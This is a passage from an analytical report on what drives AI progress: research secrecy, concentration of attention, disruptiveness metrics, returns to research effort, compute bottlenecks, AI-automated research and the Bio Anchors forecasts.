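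Companies have also become more secretive about the models themselves. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time for several of their largest models. This is direct evidence of secrecy, although a company that withholds a model's size may not have developed any new method.

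The 100 most cited AI papers of each year provide less direct evidence. Companies wrote 17 of them in 2021 and 19 in 2022, but only 6 in 2024. The drop from 19 to 6 is unlikely to be due to chance. If the companies' true share had stayed the same and papers were independent, a gap at least that large would arise less than once in a hundred comparisons.

The drop could have causes other than secrecy. Papers from 2024 have had little time to collect citations, so the list will change. The companies' share could rise if their papers gain citations more slowly than others, as might happen if surveys and applied papers from universities attract attention first. The list also always has 100 places, so company papers could have lost places to other papers even if companies published as many as before. Papers with Chinese authors took 41 places in 2024, up from 34 a year before, and papers with Australian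 authors rose from 2 to 14.

Stanford HAI attributes six of the top 100 papers in 2024 to companies, but Google researchers alone contributed to seven. The count of six must therefore exclude papers that company researchers wrote with people from universities or other institutions. Companies may have moved toward joint work and still published a good deal.

Secrecy cannot explain why the number of papers has grown more slowly than training compute. Researchers would have had to write more than 500 billion papers in 2024 for the number to have grown as fast as compute since 2013. But a few secret methods could matter more than thousands of published papers. Mertens and colleagues found that some developers have a lasting advantage in efficiency, which is consistent with this, although better data could also produce such an advantage.

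### Attention after the transformer

Researchers could also publish more papers while exploring fewer ideas. Lu and colleagues argue this based on 7.2 million English-language computer science papers published between 1990 and 2025. They think a breakthrough draws researchers to it and uses up the variety of ideas the next one would come from, and that stronger breakthroughs do this faster.

To measure attention, they picked ten keywords from each abstract, favoring words that were frequent in that abstract and rare in others. They then counted how many papers had each keyword in a given year and calculated the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality:

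G = 2(1·x₁ + 2·x₂ + … + n·xₙ)/(n·X) − (n + 1)/n

Here x₁ to xₙ are the counts for the n keywords in ascending order, and X is their sum. If four keywords appear in ten papers each, G is 0. If three appear in one paper each and the fourth in 37, G is about 0.68.

The coefficient stayed near 0.26 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, and reached 0.33 in 2025. Lu and colleagues also found the 2017 break when they used five or fifteen keywords per abstract. Inequality in citations rose from 0.60 to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly.

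This coefficient can rise as the literature grows, even if researchers' interests don't change, because additional papers bring in many words that appear only once or twice. But the coefficient was flat before 2017, when the literature was also growing, which counts against this explanation. The date alone doesn't show that the transformer caused the change. Since late 2022, language models may also have made abstracts more alike by suggesting the same words to many writers.

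Krenn and colleagues found that attention was concentrating much earlier. They linked two concepts whenever both appeared in the title or abstract of one paper, and the most connected concepts took a growing share of the links throughout their data, which start in the 1990s. Their measure of how often a concept's neighbors are linked to each other fell from 0.92 in 1999 to 0.65 in 2013. They suggest that researchers concentrated on a few methods, such as deep learning, or started to use more consistent terms. Both studies support a narrowing of attention, but their results differ on whether it began with the transformer.

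### Moves into AI

Lu and colleagues also followed 3.7 million authors with at least two papers. They labeled each author's work each year as AI, systems or theory, whichever had the most papers, and recorded a move whenever the label changed. Of the 918,862 moves, 53.81 percent were into AI.

The other 46 percent of moves includes all departures from AI as well as moves between systems and theory, so arrivals in AI exceeded departures by at least about 70,000 over 36 years. The difference is larger if many moves were between systems and theory. The method counts moves rather than people, so someone who publishes an AI paper one year and a systems paper the next, and keeps alternating, is counted as moving every year.

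The paper describes researchers who switch to AI as mid-career, because the probability of switching peaks at age 31.8. But it defines age as years since first publication, so somebody who first published at 25 would be almost 57 at the peak, which is late in a career. The fitted curve therefore contradicts the paper's statement that late-career researchers don't change fields.

Lu and colleagues also see strain in peer review. Across 73,089 reviews, reviewers' stated confidence in their own judgments fell from 3.9 to 2.9 on a five-point scale between 2017 and 2025. The early reviews come from one conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, and the other dated venues on their list start in 2021 or later. Some of the decline may therefore reflect the change in venues, even though Lu and colleagues adjusted each venue's scores to a common scale.

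### Nouns as ideas

The claim that breakthroughs exhaust ideas requires a way to count ideas. Lu and colleagues treat every distinct noun in a title or abstract as an idea. A noun is "stable" in a given year if it appears in at least ten papers that year and at least ten the next. It counts as an active idea from the first year it is stable until it has gone three years in a row without being stable, though it can become active again.

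The share of newborn ideas rose after AlexNet in 2012 and after the transformer in 2017, and fell again each time. To describe the number of active ideas, they borrowed a formula from ecology for a population that grows until it reaches the limit of its environment:

L(t) = n₀ + K/(1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

The number of ideas starts near n₀, grows fastest in year t₀ and levels off at n₀ + K, at a speed set by the constant r. After a later year t_d, the curve is multiplied by e^(−r_d(t − t_d)), so that it declines at the rate r_d. The formula was fitted separately to the years before 2012, from 2012 to 2017 (after AlexNet) and after 2017 (after the transformer). The decline was modest in the second period and severe in the third. Since 2022, the number of active ideas has reportedly begun to bend downward again, before reaching a new limit.

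The formula has six adjustable constants, and the middle period, 2012 to 2017, has at most six yearly values, so a close fit there is almost no evidence that the formula is right. The comparison between breakthroughs also relies on only two completed cycles, because Lu and colleagues consider the period since 2022 too short for a definite conclusion.

The rule for stable nouns makes the latest years especially unreliable. No noun can qualify as stable in 2025, because that would require papers from 2026 and the data come from a copy of OpenAlex made in December 2025. A noun that should qualify in 2024 could also miss the threshold if that copy lacked some papers from 2025. Both problems reduce births and increase apparent deaths at the end of the series, where the new decline appears.

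The fixed threshold of ten papers also makes the count of new ideas depend on the number of papers published. Suppose a noun appears in one abstract out of every 10,000. It will be in five papers in a year with 50,000 papers and in ten in a year with 100,000. It then counts as a new idea, although the share of abstracts that use it hasn't changed. A surge in publishing after a breakthrough would therefore raise the count of new ideas, and slower growth in publishing would make it look as if ideas were running out.

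Nouns are also a crude measure of ideas in other ways. "Covid" would count as a new idea in computer science in 2020, while "mixture of experts" would be missed because it contains no new noun. Lu and colleagues found the same cycles when they repeated the analysis with noun phrases, which answers the objection about missed ideas but not the one about words like "Covid".

They also looked for the same pattern in structural biology, where new ideas peaked once with cryo-electron microscopy, a way of imaging molecules, and again after AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. The second peak was smaller, but active ideas grew strongly then. They think AlphaFold revived research on old problems, which suggests that breakthroughs can add to a field's stock of ideas as well as use it up.

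Exhaustion of this kind might not show up in benchmark scores soon. Lu and colleagues accept that a field can get more out of its current methods while it narrows, but they worry about where the next breakthrough will come from. The highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose faster after 2024 than before, even as attention became more concentrated.

### The dispute over disruptive papers

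Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk made a broader claim in 2023. They reported that papers and patents in all fields had become less disruptive over time, meaning that fewer of them replaced earlier work as the thing later researchers cite. They used the CD index:

CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later works that cite a paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite only the references. A paper with a = 7, b = 3 and c = 10 scores 0.2. A paper gets the highest possible score, 1, when later works cite it and none of them cite its references.

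*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst and colleagues, 2024) reports a weakness in this measure. If the database lists no references for a paper, b and c are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score. Most of these papers do have references, but they are missing from the database. A plotting error had kept the affected entries out of the published charts, but they remained in the calculations. When Holst and colleagues removed them, the decline disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

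Missing references could create an apparent trend. Suppose correctly recorded papers always average a score of 0.1, and entries without references score 1. If 20 percent of the old entries lack references, the old average is 0.28. If only 5 percent of the newer entries do, the new average is about 0.15, and disruptiveness appears to have fallen by almost half.

Funk defended the result in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). He reports that a substantial decline remains with the critics' data, exclusions and preferred version of the index. He also says that the critics' dataset has worse problems with missing citations than the original, and that nearly 100 studies have found declining disruptiveness. The number of studies is less persuasive than the reanalysis, because many of them could share the same weaknesses in citation records. The two sides still disagree about whether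 any decline remains once the faulty entries are removed, so it would be unwise to base an account of AI progress on this index.

The index also fails to count AlphaFold as disruptive, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). Even a real fall in average disruptiveness doesn't necessarily mean fewer breakthroughs. If the number of breakthroughs stays constant while the number of papers doubles, the share of papers that are breakthroughs halves.

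### Production and progress

Kapoor and Narayanan describe a "production-progress paradox" in science as a whole. The number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they collected, stayed constant or slowed. For example, scientists judged Nobel-winning discoveries from recent decades about as important as earlier ones. The share of Nobel-winning work published in the 20 years before the prize fell from 90 percent in 1970 to 50 percent in 2015, although prize committees may have become slower to recognize good work.

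They doubt that science has merely used up its easy discoveries, because new tools and new fields keep opening easier questions. They give more weight to the growing number of papers. Researchers have time to read only a few, so they keep to well-known work and tend to miss unfamiliar ideas. Universities make this worse by rewarding scientists for the number of papers they publish. Part of the evidence comes from earlier work by Johan Chu and James Evans. Evans also co-wrote the study by Lu and colleagues, so the two arguments are not fully independent.

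Machine learning can produce papers without much progress for reasons particular to the field. Karl and colleagues point out that researchers seldom publish failed experiments, so others repeat them. Separate groups also solve the same problem at the same time, as happened with GoogLeNet and VGG, two well-known image-recognition networks. Researchers reviewing AI systems for detecting Covid-19 found 2,212 studies and examined the best 62 closely, but none of the 62 described a system ready for clinical use.

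In AI, however, benchmark scores rose quickly and then accelerated, while the number of papers grew by about 9 percent a year, somewhat faster than in science as a whole. Crowding by weak papers may have made academic AI research less efficient, but capability still rose, perhaps because the companies that train frontier models can test a promising idea directly without waiting for it to become well known.

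## How much progress a unit of research effort buys

Economists use a formula called an idea production function to relate how fast a technology improves to the research effort put into it and the level it has already reached. Researchers can use it to compare growth in effort with growth in software efficiency, but the result depends heavily on whether they measure effort by papers, staff or experiments.

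### The production function and its returns

The standard version goes back to the economist Charles Jones. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, write it as

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the level of the technology. For AI, A is usually software efficiency, which doubles when the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves. I is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed.

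The exponent λ measures how much the growth rate rises when more people work at the same time. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5, because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as the technology level A rises. If β is 0.5, the same effort yields half the growth rate once A has quadrupled.

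Suppose that A grows at a constant rate g_A and effort at a constant rate g_I. The left side of the formula is then constant, so the right side must be too. A^(−β) shrinks at the rate βg_A while I^λ grows at the rate λg_I, and the two must cancel:

λg_I = βg_A, so r = λ/β = g_A/g_I

The ratio r is the returns to research, the number of doublings of efficiency gained from one doubling of cumulative research effort. (The growth rates are in natural logarithms, so tripling every year is a rate of ln 3, or 1.10.)

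If copies of an AI system running on a fixed stock of chips did all the research, software progress would speed up if the return r were above 1 and slow down if it were below 1. Doubling the software's efficiency would double the number of copies, so I would rise in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A would be proportional to A^(λ−β). With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2, and each doubling of efficiency takes about 29 percent less time than the one before. With λ = 1 and β = 1.25, r is 0.8, and each doubling takes about 19 percent more time.

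### Ideas that get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020). Their most famous example is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

This is a large fall in what each researcher achieves, but it doesn't imply that r is low. An 18-fold rise in research effort over some four decades is about 7 percent a year, while doubling every two years is about 35 percent a year, roughly 5 times as fast. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find even when each doubling of effort still produces several doublings of the result.

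For the whole American economy, the returns look far lower. Erdil and colleagues report that total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labor and capital, grew by 1.41 percent a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15 percent a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. Bloom's group got about 0.32 by a slightly different method.

The dispute is mainly about how to measure research effort. Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. Erdil and colleagues tested whether this series helps to explain productivity and could not reject the hypothesis that it has no effect (p = 0.13). The research and productivity series are so closely correlated (0.974) that 67 yearly figures carry about as much information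 on the separate exponents as three independent ones. The estimate of r is reasonable if more research did drive productivity, but the data alone provide little support for that assumption.

Guzey and colleagues had already objected in 2021 that other reasonable measures of effort change the findings, especially for Moore's law. Bloom's group knew of the problem. For example, they left out the falling price of light because work on generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs contributed to it, and they could not build a series that covered all the relevant work.

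### Estimates for software

Computer chess has better data. Stockfish is an open-source chess program whose contributors test each change by playing large numbers of games on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed per day. They measured efficiency by converting playing strength into an equivalent speedup, so that a gain of 100 rating points counts as roughly a doubling of speed.

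For 2013 to 2024, they estimated returns of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). Here effort did help to explain progress (p = 0.004), though contributors may also have run more tests when progress looked promising. Dividing the growth rates, 55 percent by 23 percent, would have given 2.4, but that shortcut is accurate only near steady growth or when λ is large, and λ was about 0.4 here.

For four other fields the researchers had only one average rate of progress each. They combined it with a broad initial guess about the exponents, and measured effort by the number of people who had published on the subject:

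| Field | Time for efficiency to double | Growth rates divided | Estimated returns | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

(Logic solvers decide whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under fixed limits, such as the cheapest delivery schedule.)

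The estimates are close to the simple ratios partly because the researchers built those ratios into their starting assumptions. They also calculated the intervals on the assumption that the formula and the author count are right, so the true uncertainty is greater.

The estimated returns depend heavily on who counts as an author. The figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors grew by about 89 percent a year, compared with 9 percent for all AI papers. To count as an author in computer vision, someone had to publish on both computer vision and deep learning, and few people did so in 2012. A broader count would have started from a higher base, grown more slowly and made the returns look larger.

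Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill used a similar method for language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), counting papers on both language processing and deep learning. They estimated returns of 1.89, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses this kind of evidence to argue that automated research could overcome diminishing returns.

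### What to count as effort

Suppose software efficiency in language models triples every year. The returns then depend on the measure of effort:

| Measure of effort | Growth per year | Returns to research |
|---|---|---|
| All AI papers | 9% | 13 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 23% | 5 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3 times | 1.3 |
| Compute for the largest training runs | 4 times | 0.8 |

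The sector-wide figure and the conversion of OpenAI's staff growth come from Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The last rate comes from Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*. Companies don't publish how fast their compute for experiments grows, so the growth of training compute stands in for it.

The same software progress can therefore imply enormous returns or a feedback loop that dies out, depending on how research effort is measured. Most AI papers have nothing to do with making language models more efficient, so the first row probably overstates the returns. OpenAI's staff count tracks the relevant research more closely, but it leaves out the universities and rivals whose discoveries the company also uses. If those outside groups grew more slowly than OpenAI, including them would raise the estimated returns above 1.3.

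Even the staff figure is uncertain. Ho and Whitfill use a growth rate of 0.85, which means staff grows 2.3-fold each year, but elsewhere in the same post they write that AI companies are "almost doubling" their staff. If staff doubled each year, the estimated returns would be 1.6.

They also measure effort as a combination of staff and compute. They guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending and estimate that OpenAI's annual spending on compute grew 3.7-fold a year, a continuous growth rate of 1.3. Effort then grows at 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15. They put the growth rate of software progress at 1.1, so the returns are about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold.

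The rate of software progress is uncertain too. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses in Epoch AI's newsletter, every return in the table roughly doubles. But Ho also points out that in models of this kind, the gains attributed to research effort include those that scale-dependent innovations bring as training runs grow. Excluding those gains would lower the returns.

### Compute for experiments

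Since researchers need compute to test their ideas, a company could hire twice as many of them and make little extra progress if they had to share the same chips.

Published figures on how companies divide their compute are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI cites media reports suggesting that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute that year for every three on training compute. Both could be right if much of the spending labeled as training went to trial runs and unreleased models.

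What matters for the returns is whether researchers can make up for missing compute. They might choose experiments more carefully, for example, or learn more from small ones. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, in the formula

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

F is effective research effort, K is research compute, L is labor and γ is the weight on compute. Above σ = 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a lack of the other. Below 1 they are complements, and the scarcer input limits the result. With equal weights and a fixed amount of compute, extra labor raises effort by these factors:

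| Elasticity σ | Effort with 100 times the labor | Effort with unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | no limit |

Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* includes an example that matches the row for 0.83. He calculates that with this elasticity (ρ = −0.2), an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Even with complementarity this mild, compute would prevent any further acceleration.

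### One dataset, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. How strongly it responds reveals the elasticity:

ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is the wage and p is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2.6 percent more compute per employee, σ is 2.6.

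The first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. As compute became much cheaper relative to wages, companies bought so much more of it that its share of their research spending rose. This evidence suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes.

The second version assumes that researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models. It replaces K with the number of such experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

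The rising price of experiments explains the reversal. If the largest models use four times as much compute each year and chips deliver 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, a frontier-sized experiment becomes about 2.7 times as expensive each year. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute even as experiments became more expensive, as buyers do when they can't do without something.

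Neither estimate is strong. The researchers had 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although the years they list for the four companies add up to 25. They relied on job advertisements and salary websites for many of the wages, and the headcounts include people who don't do research.

They also had no series for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a single figure for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the second version most, because it implies that every company could always run the same number of frontier experiments. The second version's close fit to the data (an R² of 0.98) is also weaker evidence than it seems, since training compute appears on both sides of the equation. The first version has better data, but if it were correct, adding training compute should not have changed the answer.

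The implications of the estimated returns for automated research depend on σ. If σ is above 1, AI labor can replace compute, and progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of chips when r is also above 1. If σ is exactly 1, only labor's share of the returns matters. With Ho and Whitfill's guess of one-third for that share, their estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63. If σ is below 1, progress can accelerate without more chips only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have caused the same acceleration.

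Better software can ease the compute bottleneck when a company tests ideas on models of a fixed capability, because more efficient training lets it run more tests with the same compute. If it always tests on frontier models and the frontier keeps advancing, the gain disappears, because each new model uses the compute that was saved.

### When AI does part of the research

Counting people as the labor in research made sense while people did nearly all of it. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed nothing before 2025, although they call 2024 borderline. For a system that can fully replace a researcher, they write labor as

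L = H + AK_inf/c

where H is the number of human researchers, K_inf is the inference compute spent on research and c is the compute needed to run one AI researcher. Inference compute then becomes a research input, alongside staff and experiments.

Counting AI labor as research effort can change the estimated returns considerably. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and AI systems that do the work of 500 more. A year later it has 2,000 researchers, three times the inference compute and three times the efficiency, so the AI systems do the work of 4,500 people. Staff has doubled, but total labor has grown 4.3-fold. Since efficiency tripled, the estimated returns are 1.6 if only people count and 0.75 if AI labor counts too.

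Companies have begun to report how much research their systems do, but each has chosen its own measure. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks lasting a few days, under human direction. Neither measure shows how much research output has grown. For example, if writing code took 40 percent of researchers' time and became instant, they would get at most 1.7 times as much done, assuming the rest of their work went no faster.

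Another of Anthropic's measures comes closer. Tadepalli describes how the company sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The company used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

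Tadepalli's model gives a sense of what 26 percent could be worth. If a share α of research tasks needs no human work and AI labor is unlimited, research capacity reaches at most

L/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, L is human labor only, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between research tasks. With α at 0.26, the limit is 1.35 times the human-only level if tasks can't replace one another at all (σ = 0), and about 2.2 times at his preferred σ of 0.61. Even these limits are too high for Anthropic, because people still supervised the work that Claude led.

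Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. They add together two effects on the rate of discovery. Existing discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable models, which help with the research. Progress accelerates without more staff or chips if a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises the rate of new improvements by more than 1 percent in total. If the first effect contributes 0.4 percent and the second 0.5 percent, progress continues but its growth rate falls.

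They measure capability by the Epoch Capabilities Index and calculate that this condition requires each additional point to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. From the speedups that AI engineers report, they estimate that each point has raised it by about 9 percent since the first coding agents appeared. Over ten points, or roughly nine months of progress at the recent pace, productivity would rise to 2.4 times its starting level at 9 percent a point and to 4 times at 15 percent.

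If these numbers are right, the feedback is real but too weak to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough and think the effect of each point has been growing. The estimate also relies on engineers' reports of their own speed, and a company's research as a whole may speed up less than its engineering. To improve the estimate, Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how fast efficiency grows internally, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances AI produces.

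### More copies or better ones

The standard production function treats research effort as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The same problem arises when the weak researchers are millions of copies of an AI system.

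His model therefore has two kinds of return. Efficiency returns measure how fast AI's compute needs fall on tasks it can already do, relative to the growth of research effort. Capability returns measure how fast the tasks that only people can do shrink as a share of research. Both must exceed 1 for progress to keep accelerating with fixed compute and staff. Efficiency has to improve because a fixed number of chips must cover more and more tasks, and people remain the bottleneck on the tasks AI can't do unless its capability improves too.

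Tadepalli measures effort by staff growth at leading AI companies, a rate of 0.86. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92, so the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. He estimates the capability returns at 3.45. For this estimate, he assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than METR's time horizon, and he uses the time people took on METR's test tasks to estimate how much research work consists of longer tasks. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people.

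He then ran 200,000 simulations, varying all the inputs over plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49 percent of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the share depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations, and uncertainty about efficiency growth mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined.

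That rate is an average of four estimates that measure different things:

| Source of the estimate | Growth rate | Weight | Efficiency returns from this source alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling price of running models at a fixed score | 1.17 | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Training compute for language models | 0.99 | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 0.09 | 1/6 | 0.10 |

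The first source gets half the weight because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on inference efficiency. But that source covers only a few open models over a short period. If all four sources had equal weight, the efficiency returns would be 0.92, below the threshold. The last row excludes gains from scale-dependent innovations such as the transformer. It shows how low the returns would be if developers could no longer benefit from larger training runs and found no new methods of that kind.

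The capability returns also rest on little data. Only 15 of the tasks that Tadepalli used took people longer than four hours, and his estimate of how much work remains at greater lengths depends on those 15. When he included tasks longer than one hour, the estimate of how quickly that work shrinks fell by more than half, which would lower the capability returns to about 1.4. The model also leaves out experiment compute, so even if both returns exceed 1, a shortage of chips for testing ideas could stop the acceleration.

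## Forecasts based on compute and forecasts based on research effort

Forecasters have to choose growth rates for compute and software in advance, so a failed forecast can show which rate they misjudged. The best-known forecast based on compute is *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020 while working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

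### Biological anchors

Cotra asked when a developer could first afford enough compute to train such a system. She estimated how much compute it would take with the methods of 2020, how fast better methods would reduce that amount, how fast compute would get cheaper, and how much developers would spend. For the first estimate she used the human brain as a guide, since it shows that general intelligence is possible, and made six comparisons:

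| Comparison | Compute needed with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight | Time for the requirement to halve | Most it could fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Brain-sized network, short tasks | 10³¹ | 15% | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Human genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Brain-sized network, medium tasks | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
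| Brain-sized network, long tasks | 10³⁸ | 20% | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| All of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

(The remaining 10 percent of the weight covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. The genome row assumes a model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes. The three network rows differ in how long the model must work before it learns whether it succeeded.)

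The model gave a probability of about 8 percent by 2030, 47 percent by 2050 and 78 percent by 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median.

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's main error was underestimating software progress. He relies on John Crox's comparison of the Bio Anchors model's inputs with Epoch AI's data. Cotra's forecasts of spending and chip prices were close, but she assumed that software efficiency would grow by about 30 percent a year, whereas Epoch AI's figure is about 200 percent, a tripling each year. The Epoch AI figure is an uncertain estimate from Ho and colleagues. Cotra had warned readers that she had done "very little research into algorithmic progress trends".

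Cotra's main evidence was Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. She assumed a slower rate because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on general ability. On a logarithmic scale, this adjustment accounts for about 30 percent of the gap between her rate and threefold annual growth. The rest comes from relying on AlexNet, an easy target that could not reveal methods whose advantage grows in large training runs. Part of what she missed may therefore be a benefit of scaling up compute rather than a faster supply of new ideas.

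The last column of the table matters as much as the rate. GPT-3's training compute was about 100 billion times too small for the medium-task network, the comparison with the most weight. A rough calculation gives the years needed to close that gap:

| Software progress | Compute grows 3.6-fold a year | Compute doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold a year, at most 1,000-fold in all | 16 years | 27 years |
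| 3-fold a year, at most 1,000-fold in all | 14 years | 27 years |
| 3-fold a year, no limit | 11 years | 14 years |

The first row uses Cotra's assumptions about software for this comparison, and Alexander takes the 3.6-fold growth in compute from Epoch AI. If software improved threefold a year, it would reach the thousandfold limit in just over six years, so correcting the rate alone changes little, and it changes nothing if compute only doubles every year. Cotra expected spending to grow rapidly until about 2025 and more slowly afterward, which made her dates more sensitive to the limit on software.

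Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, had criticized the model for using single values for rates like these instead of ranges, which would have shown how uncertain the date was. With single values, the model gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as many forecasters now expect.

The 2050 forecast cannot be checked yet, because transformative AI has not arrived. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into a later model by Tom Davidson, which includes AI speeding up its own development, the estimated date was 2030. Alexander points out that this matches current opinion, but current opinion is also a forecast. In *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that the hard part was estimating the compute required, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. Such an error would mean that the brain was a poor guide to how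 much effective compute transformative AI takes, which would not favor either explanation.

### Which errors bear on compute or research

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. Her most important reason was that she had lowered the bar from AI that could do almost everything a remote worker can to AI that could automate most machine learning research. That change is unrelated to how fast compute or software improves. She also found that a dollar had bought nearly ten times as much compute in 2020 as she had assumed. In the calculation above, a factor of ten shifts the date by only about one to three years, depending on how fast compute and software improve.

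The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament in 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. Rose Hadshar and the institute put the superforecasters' answers into Cotra's model, which gave transformative AI a 35 percent chance by 2070 and 60 percent by 2100. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimates of chip prices and of the cost of the largest training run already suggested that the tournament's forecasts about compute were inaccurate. The tournament's software question was about how much further efficiency would improve on AlexNet, so even a perfect answer would have provided little information about large language models.

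Errors in forecasts of benchmark scores are harder to interpret. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reports that recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. An expert could have forecast too low a score by expecting either too little compute or too little from research. To find out which, the institute would have to ask each expert to forecast compute as well as the score.

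Cotra's recent forecasts have the same limitation. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she scored her predictions for 2025 and found them somewhat too high for benchmarks and far too low for revenue, which pays for both chips and researchers. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon METR measures would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March she thought this was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

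She extrapolated a trend over time, so her error does not show which input grew faster than expected. The error may be partly due to the measure itself. A month of programming usually divides into smaller jobs more easily than an hour does. If AI systems can reliably split up long projects and hand over the parts, their time horizon could jump from days to months with only a modest gain in ability.

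### Research effort in the AI Futures model

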